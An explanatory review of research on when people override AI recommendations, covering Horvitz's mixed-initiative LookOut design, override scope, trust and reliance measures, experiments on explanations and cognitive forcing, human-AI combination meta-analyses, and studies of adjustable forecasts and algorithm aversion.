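# Overriding AI recommendations: what users can change and whether the change lasts

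## What an override is and where it can go

Decision-support and recommender systems are computer programs that suggest what a person might do, choose, read or watch. A map application proposes a route, hospital software warns a doctor about a prescription, and a video site queues the next clip. All such suggestions, including scores, rankings and warnings, are called recommendations, and a person may follow them or not. An override is a person's decision to go against a recommendation or set it aside.

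Organisations usually keep a person in charge because the person might catch the software's mistakes. This raises the questions of whether people override the right recommendations and whether the software behaves differently after an override.

### Four ways to respond

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early example, LookOut, a scheduling assistant that Microsoft Research built on top of the Outlook email program. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates from the text how likely the user is to want the calendar. If a colleague has proposed lunch on Thursday, the program may offer to create an appointment. If the user agrees, it fills in the date, time and subject.

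The user can accept the offer by saying "yes" or "do it". If the user rejects it by saying "no" or "go away", or by closing the message, the animated assistant nods and disappears. If the user ignores it, LookOut waits a while and then withdraws. The user can also modify the result, for instance by letting LookOut draft the lunch appointment and then moving it from noon to one o'clock before saving.

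A log shows clearly when a user accepts or rejects a recommendation, but the record of an ignored one is the same whether the user disagreed, was busy or never noticed it. Ignoring a recommendation sets it aside and so counts as an override, but it is poor evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Modifying is an adjustment short of outright rejection, and it is awkward to count. Logging the edited lunch as "accepted" hides the user's correction, while logging it as "rejected" hides that part of the draft was useful.

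An override cannot help when the system fails to make a recommendation. LookOut keeps an icon on the screen for this case, so that the user can start the service by hand.

### How far a correction reaches

If the user has moved the lunch to one o'clock, LookOut's proposal for the next lunch invitation depends on the scope of the correction, meaning how far it reaches. The scope depends on what the software keeps.

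| Scope | What the system keeps | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| This decision | Nothing that it will use again | The same recommendation returns in the same situation |
| This case or session | A flag on a record, or a short-term memory | The recommendation changes for one patient, file or conversation |
| This user | A saved setting or a profile | The recommendation changes wherever this person meets it |
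| All users | A changed rule or a retrained model | The recommendation changes for everyone, including people who never objected |

An override or adjustment carries forward when it changes what the system recommends later. Storing it is not enough, because a program can log every override for an auditor without using the log to make later recommendations.

Overrides in LookOut differ in scope. Horvitz describes learning in the model that estimates whether a message calls for the calendar and in the model of how long to wait before offering help. He doesn't describe any in the part that extracts dates and times from text. If that part does not learn, a user who moves lunch from noon to one o'clock changes only that week's appointment, and LookOut will suggest noon again the following week.

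Other corrections carry over to the user's later sessions. Some are explicit signals, which the user gives on purpose, such as setting a fixed delay before LookOut offers anything. Others are implicit signals, which LookOut infers from behaviour. If the user opens the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stores that message as relevant to scheduling and later refines its model on the stored examples, possibly without the user ever knowing.

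Changes made by the developer have the widest scope. LookOut came with a model that Microsoft had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. For one person's correction to reach every user, someone has to collect it, judge that it suits other people too, and release a new model or rule.

With LookOut, the person who overrides the recommendation is also the person whose lunch it affects. In lending, hiring and bail, they are different people. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the "human-in-the-loop" as a decision-maker who can override the AI's initial recommendation. The loan officer or the judge fits this definition. The applicant or the defendant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and may never see the recommendation. Decision subjects cannot override the recommendation, but they can contest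 it, which means challenging it or the resulting decision with reasons so that someone must reconsider. Some legal systems grant a right to do this.

### When a system should act at all

Horvitz's paper is best known for its account of mixed-initiative interaction, a design in which either the system or the user may start, change or stop a step of a shared task. At the time, interface researchers disagreed over whether to build software agents that sense what the user is doing and act on it, or better tools for users to operate directly. Horvitz argued for combining the two and offered twelve principles for doing so. Several concern what happens when the software guesses wrong: users should be able to start and stop a service efficiently, rejecting an offer should take little effort, users should be able to refine a result, and the system should keep learning from what it observes. Mutlu,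 who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presents the paper as the foundational framework for software that acts without being asked.

Its central rule uses expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is. The user either has the goal in question (to schedule something) or does not, and the system either acts or does not. That makes four outcomes, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1. Write p for the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence in the message. Then:

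- value of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- value of not acting = p × u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(no act, no goal)

The system should act only when the first value is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*:

p* = C ÷ (C + B)

C is the utility lost by taking an unwanted action, u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and B is the utility gained by taking a wanted one, u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal).

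Horvitz gives no worked figures, so the ones here are invented. If the user wants the calendar, opening it for them is worth 1.0 and leaving them to open it by hand is worth 0.6. If the user wants nothing, staying quiet is worth 1.0 and opening the calendar is worth 0.4. Then C is 0.6 (1.0 − 0.4), B is 0.4 (1.0 − 0.6), and p* is 0.6. If LookOut estimates a 50% chance that the user wants to schedule something, it should stay quiet, because 50% is below p*.

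The threshold p* depends on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar is worse for a user deep in another task, and lowering its utility from 0.4 to 0.2 raises p* to about 0.67. Not getting wanted help is worse for a user in a hurry. If that utility drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the others keep their original values, p* falls to about 0.43, so the same 50% estimate now justifies acting.

The system's third option is to ask first, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but a little slower than a wanted one. Suppose that asking is worth 0.9 if the user has the goal and 0.8 if not. There are then two thresholds instead of one. The system should do nothing if the probability that the user has the goal is below 0.4, ask if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8.

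By the same arithmetic, making a recommendation easier to dismiss lowers the threshold for offering it, because an unwanted one does less harm. If dismissing the calendar takes one word and an unwanted appearance is therefore worth 0.9 instead of 0.4, p* drops from 0.6 to 0.2. A system that follows the rule would then make offers even when they have only a one-in-five chance of being welcome. Each is easy to reject, but a long run of them may not be, and four fixed utilities for a single offer do not capture that.

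LookOut users could enter their own utilities or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. This correction applies only to that user, but it is more powerful than saying "no" because it affects every later offer. However, the threshold works only as well as the estimate of p behind it, and a user who never opens the settings gets the designer's default assumption about how disruptive an interruption is.

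### Trust and reliance

Accepting an offer is a behaviour, and people's behaviour doesn't always match their trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people deal with automated machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because intentions and practical constraints also affect what the person does. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

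Lee and See describe people relying on automation too much, which they call misuse, and too little, which they call disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Both kinds of failure depend partly on calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches the system's capability and its reliability on the task at hand. Trust can also have poor resolution, meaning that it changes little when the system's capability changes a lot. Someone whose trust has poor resolution will struggle to tell which recommendations to follow and which to override.

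How much users say they rely on an AI only partly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the AI in a questionnaire followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. A survey showing that users trust a system is therefore weak evidence about how often they override it, and no evidence that they override it when they should.

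### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring it by counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, because this count includes cases in which the person had already reached the same answer alone. When the AI only confirms the person's view, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

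Their remedy is to record a first decision before the advice appears. The person decides, sees the recommendation, and decides again. The researchers drop every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, and compute two shares from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the correct advice.
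- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, so whenever a person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. In 100 disagreements, the AI is right 60 times. User A overrides 15 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. User B overrides 25 wrong ones and no correct ones.

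| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of correct recommendations (out of 60) | 15 | 0 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations (out of 40) | 10 | 25 |
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 | 60 ÷ 60 = 1.0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625 |
| Correct final decisions | 55 | 85 |

A and B would look identical on a dashboard that showed only the override rate. But B scores higher than the 60 the AI would have scored alone, and A scores lower. A's overrides match what chance would produce, since someone who overrode a quarter of the recommendations at random would, on average, override 15 of the 60 correct ones and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. When overrides are random, the two measures add up to 1 on average, so their sum is a useful check on whether a person can tell good advice from bad.

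The same check can be applied to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They had advice from a model that was right 86% of the time overall but wrong on half of the 16 reviews selected for the study. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. These add up to about 100%, because participants switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (about 28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%). The second figure therefore mostly reflects people sticking to their first answer, although the researchers read it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the interface also highlighted the words that had swayed the model, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Participants in that group did distinguish right advice from wrong, though not by much, and the improvement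 in the first figure only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Average trust scores barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so this is another case where behaviour changed but attitudes did not.

A single score can also hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were better at switching to correct advice than people whose explanations only listed the features behind it. They were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily produce, so the gain did not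 come from catching errors.

An override rate alone doesn't show how good the overrides are. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right in 70% of cases and a person overrides 30% of its recommendations, the final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct. Even combined with the AI's accuracy, the rate only sets limits on how accurate the final decisions can be. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who overrides more than a fifth of its recommendations must end up less accurate than the AI alone, however well they choose which ones to override.

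Both measures require a first decision, made before the person sees the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real workplaces show the recommendation from the start, so no such decision exists. Asking for one may also change the outcome, because people can anchor on their first guess. Both measures also require a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may not have a single one.

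*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the plain accuracy of the final decisions, ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, so they provide weak evidence about doctors or judges. Most of the experiments measured one-off interactions, and the review describes people's ability to contest or change the AI's advice as under-explored. The best available measures therefore describe overrides with the narrowest scope, which settle a single decision. Researchers know much less about how people behave when an override can change the next recommendation.

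## Experiments on whether people override the right recommendations

Most of the evidence on whether people override the right recommendations comes from experiments in which participants answer once before they see the AI's recommendation and once after, as in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study.

### Answer, advice, answer

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, ran a typical version online. Their participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would complete their degrees or drop out. The stated aim was to direct extra help to those at risk. Each participant judged 15 students, one at a time:

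1. The participant reads a table of data about the student, including grades, credits, family background and debt.
2. The participant chooses "complete" or "drop out".
3. The AI's prediction appears. Three of the four groups also see an explanation of it.
4. The participant makes a final choice, which may be the same or different.
5. The next student appears. Nobody tells the participant whether the last answer was right.

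The researchers needed an AI that made mistakes, but simple models were right more than 95% of the time on this task. So they wrote the predictions themselves for some groups and weakened a real model for others, so that about 73% of the predictions were correct.

The 283 participants in the analysis were right 65.5% of the time on their first answers and 72.3% on their final ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good recommendations from bad. But they would have done better in these cases by always switching. The switching rates imply that the AI was right in a little over 60% of the disagreements, while the participants' final answers were right in about 55%.

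Participants changed their first answer in only 0.68% of cases where the AI's prediction matched it. People who review their answer after seeing the AI's prediction therefore correct almost none of the mistakes they share with the AI.

The design is good for comparing interfaces because researchers know the correct answers and decide where the AI errs. They can show two groups the same mistakes, change one feature of the screen for one group, and count how many mistakes each group catches.

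Spillner and colleagues' experiment leaves out much of what matters when people use AI at work. A wrong answer harmed no student, half of the final choices took less than six seconds, and each person used the system for 15 questions. Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn which kinds of cases the AI got wrong, and nothing they did changed its later predictions.

Spillner and colleagues found signs that a first answer anchors people. The longer people had spent on it, the less likely they were to give it up. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation straight away, an effect some designers want.

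### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing functions would stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. These functions are design features that make people think at the moment of deciding.

The analysis included 199 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from a second list. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and proposed replacing the one that had the next most carbohydrate, which contained little.

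Each participant answered two blocks of questions, each with a different, randomly chosen design. One design had no AI. In two ordinary designs, the recommendation and an explanation appeared at once, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs forced some thought:

- On demand: the recommendation stayed hidden until the participant clicked to see it.
- Update: the participant answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change the answer.
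- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the recommendation appeared after 30 seconds.

The results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove, were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

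The ordinary designs helped people overall but made their answers much worse when the AI was wrong. On those questions, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people shown a recommendation almost never did. Forcing recovered a little under half of that loss.

Overall accuracy did not improve, though. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have overridden more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one, but this experiment gives no reason to expect fewer mistakes in total.

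The benefit was smaller for the whole task. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 3% to 9%. The share who followed the AI on both choices fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

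Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The more participants trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user preference could therefore end up with the one in which users are least likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

The forcing designs did not help everyone equally. The researchers split participants into two halves by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Both halves became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But the share of fully correct answers rose clearly only in the half that scored higher, from 2% to 11%. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The people who gained most also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary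 ones.

### What explanations change

Designers often add explanations in the hope that users will notice when the AI's reasoning is faulty, but this works only if users read the explanations. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

The test was harsh, because it used the easiest student in the set and the AI's prediction matched what every participant had already chosen. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This may be a sensible use of time, but it means that people pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

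When participants disagreed with the AI, explanations in bar charts or written text made them more likely to switch to its recommendation, while colouring the data table had no clear effect. All three kinds of explanation gave the same information about how much each piece of student data had counted towards the prediction. The results table shows how often participants who disagreed with the AI switched when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gap between the two rates shows how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones.

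| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Written explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 |
| Written explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6 |

Written explanations persuaded newcomers about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. More experienced people were less swayed by the text, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they did not test the differences between these small groups for significance. The figures are a reason to be cautious about explanations, but they are too weak to rank the formats.

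*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health claims, found that AI advice with a bad explanation changed people's beliefs about as much as advice with no explanation. Better explanations were more persuasive, but the quality of the explanation had a much smaller effect than seeing any AI advice at all.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined why explanations might lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, again answering before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of it so that half of the recommendations were wrong. About half of the participants also saw how each feature of the car had affected the estimate.

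The recommendations reduced the number of correct answers overall. Over the 12 cars, the average participant gave up 1.0 correct answers to follow a wrong recommendation and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following a right recommendation.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw explanations rated it more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong recommendations. Among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted fewer wrong recommendations. This link was weaker than the opposite one through competence and responsibility, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent accepted more wrong recommendations.

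Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency raises reliance more readily than it helps people correct their own mistaken beliefs. Their results support the claim about reliance better than they support the comparison. The overall link between perceived transparency and switching was almost the same for right recommendations (0.174) and wrong ones (0.173), and differed only when the analysis separated the indirect links through trust and responsibility.

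It is also unclear whether finding the AI transparent made people follow it, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not assign how transparent people found the AI. People already inclined to trust it may have rated it as clearer. The correlation between seeing an explanation and accepting wrong recommendations was only 0.105, which chance could produce in a sample of 200. The safer reading is that people who find an AI transparent follow it more, whether it is right or wrong.

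### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Letting people override an AI is supposed to make the final decision better than the AI's own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether it does. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly reflect how well people choose when to accept or override it.

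The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An organisation that looked only at the first figure would conclude that the AI had helped its staff, but would miss that, on average, using only the stronger of the two would have worked better.

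People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

They illustrate this with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks:

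| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If this explanation is right, human overrides are least useful where the AI is much better than the staff, which is also where an organisation has the most reason to buy it. There can still be legal or ethical reasons for a person to decide, but greater accuracy is a poor argument for having a person decide in these cases.

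The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a performance loss on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and a gain on creating content (g = 0.19), although the gain was not distinguishable from zero. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any one system.

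The AI systems in that review were mostly older ones that do not generate text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in their first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes because few of the experiments also tested the AI by itself. The tasks and participants differ between the two reviews, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

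The newer analysis needs more caution than the first because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it is less directly about overriding. Still, it repeats the first analysis's result, which makes that result hard to dismiss as a product of older, weaker AI.

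*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 review and offers a more hopeful reading. Most of those studies gave participants no help in learning, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. When participants received both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the pair tended to fall short of that mark. People may need to see some outcomes before they can recognise a sound explanation.

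If so, the standard experiment underestimates what people could do in a job where they soon learn whether they were right. But the reanalysis compares separate studies that also differ in other ways, so an experiment that varies feedback directly would be a better test.

Agreement with an AI is no better a measure of benefit among professionals than among online volunteers, even though professionals have more knowledge to draw on. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied greatly between the studies. In the MRI study, clinicians tended to keep their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

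### Letting users help produce the recommendation

In all these experiments, users acted only after the AI had finished. A mixed-initiative design can involve them earlier. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) describes a test of this approach in which 28 people named uncommon birds from photographs. Almost none of them could do this alone, and in a test beforehand they identified fewer than one bird in five on average.

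Each participant judged eight birds in each of three versions of the task. In the ordinary version, they looked at a photograph and asked the AI for its answer. In another, they first described at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings, and the AI then named the species. In the most collaborative version, the AI also suggested which features to describe. After each answer, participants said whether they agreed, disagreed or were not sure.

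Participants agreed with 34% of the AI's answers in the ordinary version, 50% when they described the bird themselves and 48% when the AI guided the description. Their rating for working as a team with the AI was 2.36 out of 5 in the ordinary version and 3.71 in the guided one, and three-quarters of them chose the guided version for future use.

Participants agreed with the AI more often, but they could not tell which of its answers were correct. The AI was right about five of the eight birds in each version. When participants described the bird themselves, they accepted 51% of the correct answers and 49% of the wrong ones. With guidance, they accepted 47% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high in the guided version as in the ordinary one.

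What participants told the AI also had no effect on its answers, which Gomez and colleagues had fixed in advance so that all three versions would be equally accurate. The experiment shows that people agree more with a system when they believe they have contributed, even if their contribution changes nothing. It cannot show whether real contributions from users would improve a recommendation. Experiments in which people can adjust forecasts raise a similar question about whether people value the control or the result.

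Users' real contributions might still be of limited use for catching the AI's mistakes. In the guided version, the AI had suggested about 84% of the features in the final descriptions. A user who reports only on what the system suggests is unlikely to supply the detail that would reveal its mistake.

People and AI can also work on separate parts of a task. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that set this division in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, including when the benchmark was the better of the person and the AI. Those comparisons were exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

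A more radical proposal is to stop giving people a finished recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Researchers have built several systems that recommend a treatment plan, but according to Sivaraman and colleagues, hospitals have not adopted any of them, partly because the systems do not fit how doctors make decisions.

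They argue that a doctor given a finished plan can either accept it or go back to their own judgement, and has to do extra work to find out which is better. If the plan is mostly sound but rests on one mistaken assumption, the doctor must first find that assumption, which may not be visible. Support that arrives in pieces while the doctor is still thinking is easier to correct. In one of their prototypes, the doctor selects a plan and then sees the predicted risk that the patient will need a further drug, along with how often similar patients received that plan. A doctor who distrusts the risk estimate can still use the comparison with similar patients.

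Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they worked through difficult cases. Some information helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the patient's data, and other information led them to consider alternatives. They valued information that fitted the question they were working on and added to what they already knew.

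This evidence shows how doctors think and what they find useful, but not whether they catch more of the AI's mistakes. The bird experiment gives reason to doubt that they do, since involving people earlier made them accept more wrong answers. However, its participants were novices who still received a finished answer at the end, so the result may not apply to experts who receive none. A direct test would put the same error into a finished plan for one group of physicians and into a single piece of information for another, and count how many in each group noticed.

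Giving doctors separate pieces of information, such as risk estimates, instead of a complete recommendation also makes the system's influence harder to trace, as Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge. The software can record an override when a doctor rejects a recommended plan. But if a doctor looks at a risk estimate and then chooses a different plan, the record doesn't show whether the estimate was wrong or steered the doctor away from a dangerous option, so the system can learn little from it.

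## Forecasts that people are allowed to adjust

In most of the advice experiments, participants had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. A forecast is usually a number, such as next month's sales, so a person can accept most of it and still move it up or down. Being able to adjust a good forecast might make people more willing to use it, and their changes might make it better or worse. The evidence that people use adjustable forecasts more is much stronger than the evidence that their adjustments help.

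Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. They had previously found that most people chose an algorithm's forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance. People who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better, a reluctance known as algorithm aversion. Outcomes such as exam results and sales are only partly predictable, so every forecasting algorithm makes mistakes, and people who refuse to use an imperfect one will end up using almost none.

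### The student forecasts

Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 real high school students and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A forecast of 70 predicted that the student had done better than about 70% of test-takers. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students used the same nine facts. The researchers truthfully told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

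The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the real scores on average, and they lost $1 of it for each further 5 percentiles of error. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- No changes: participants chose between the model's forecasts exactly as they stood and their own forecasts.
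- Adjust by 10: participants who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- Change 10: participants who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked.
- Use freely: participants saw every forecast from the model and could enter any number.

People in the first three groups chose once, before they started forecasting, whether to use the model for all 20 students. Those who declined never saw its forecasts. The "use freely" group did not have this choice.

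The second study recruited 816 people through Mechanical Turk, with a smaller bonus of up to $0.50, and tested much tighter limits.

| Study | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% | – |
| First | Move each by up to 10 | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
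| Second | Nothing | 47% | – |
| Second | Move each by up to 10 | 71% | 5.0 |
| Second | Move each by up to 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second | Move each by up to 2 | 68% | 1.3 |

Participants who could move a forecast by 2 percentiles chose to use the model almost as often as those who could move it by 10. The model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could do very little to repair it. Expecting to fix the model was therefore probably not why participants chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more. Participants didn't use all the control they had. Those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average, even though those with a limit of 10 moved them by 5.

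The effect does not seem to be specific to algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a statistical model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person. Permission to adjust by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%. People may dislike committing in advance to any forecast they cannot adjust.

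Part of the effect may also come from the instructions. To make sure participants understood the rules, the researchers had them type a sentence describing their own condition. So just before deciding whether to use the model, people in the "no changes" group typed that they would not be able to change its estimates. Typing this could make the model less attractive than the rule alone would.

### Why more use can reduce errors

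In both studies, the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the "no changes" group. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more people in the "no changes" group relying on their own judgement, which was less accurate than the model. That group was no worse at forecasting than the others, and the adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse.

A rough calculation shows that permission to adjust can still improve accuracy by getting more people to use the model. In the third study, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who chose to use the model unchanged and 24.5 for those who chose to rely on themselves. Suppose that 47% of people use the model and the rest forecast alone, as in the "no changes" group of the second study. The average error across everyone would be about 21.5. If permission to adjust raised use to 71%, and the adjustments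 neither helped nor harmed accuracy, the average would fall to about 20.0. The adjustments could add about 2 percentiles of error to the model's forecasts before they cancelled the benefit.

These figures come from two different studies, and people who choose to forecast alone may be worse forecasters than average, so the calculation explains how the effect arises but does not measure its size. In the calculation, the average error is lowest, at 18.2, when everyone uses the model unchanged. Letting people adjust the forecasts is a way to get them to use a good model that they would otherwise refuse. Accuracy is a weaker reason to allow adjustments where an organisation can apply the model without anyone's agreement, although Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees forced to follow an imperfect model may become dissatisfied or press for a change.

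Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can lead more of them to use it without making them more accurate. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, 1,040 people ranked American states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by 4.3 places on average. Only 47% of participants chose to use it when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 75% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 places and 77% when they could replace any 10 of its 20 forecasts. The people who could replace 10 forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change none.

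Part of the explanation is that they made large changes. On the 10 forecasts they could change, people who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 4.2 places, compared with 1.8 for those with a limit of 5 places. The people in this group who rejected the model also forecast badly, with an average error of 9.0 places, compared with 7.7 for those who rejected it in the "no changes" group.

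The people who could use the airline model freely did better than either of those groups, perhaps because seeing a forecast pulls people towards it. In the first student study, participants in the "use freely" group, who saw the model's forecasts and could enter any number, made forecasts that were on average 8.2 percentiles away from the model's. The average was 18.7 percentiles in the "no changes" group, who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Nobody in the "use freely" group had an average error above 28 percentiles, so seeing the model's forecasts seems to have prevented the worst results even when people could change them freely.

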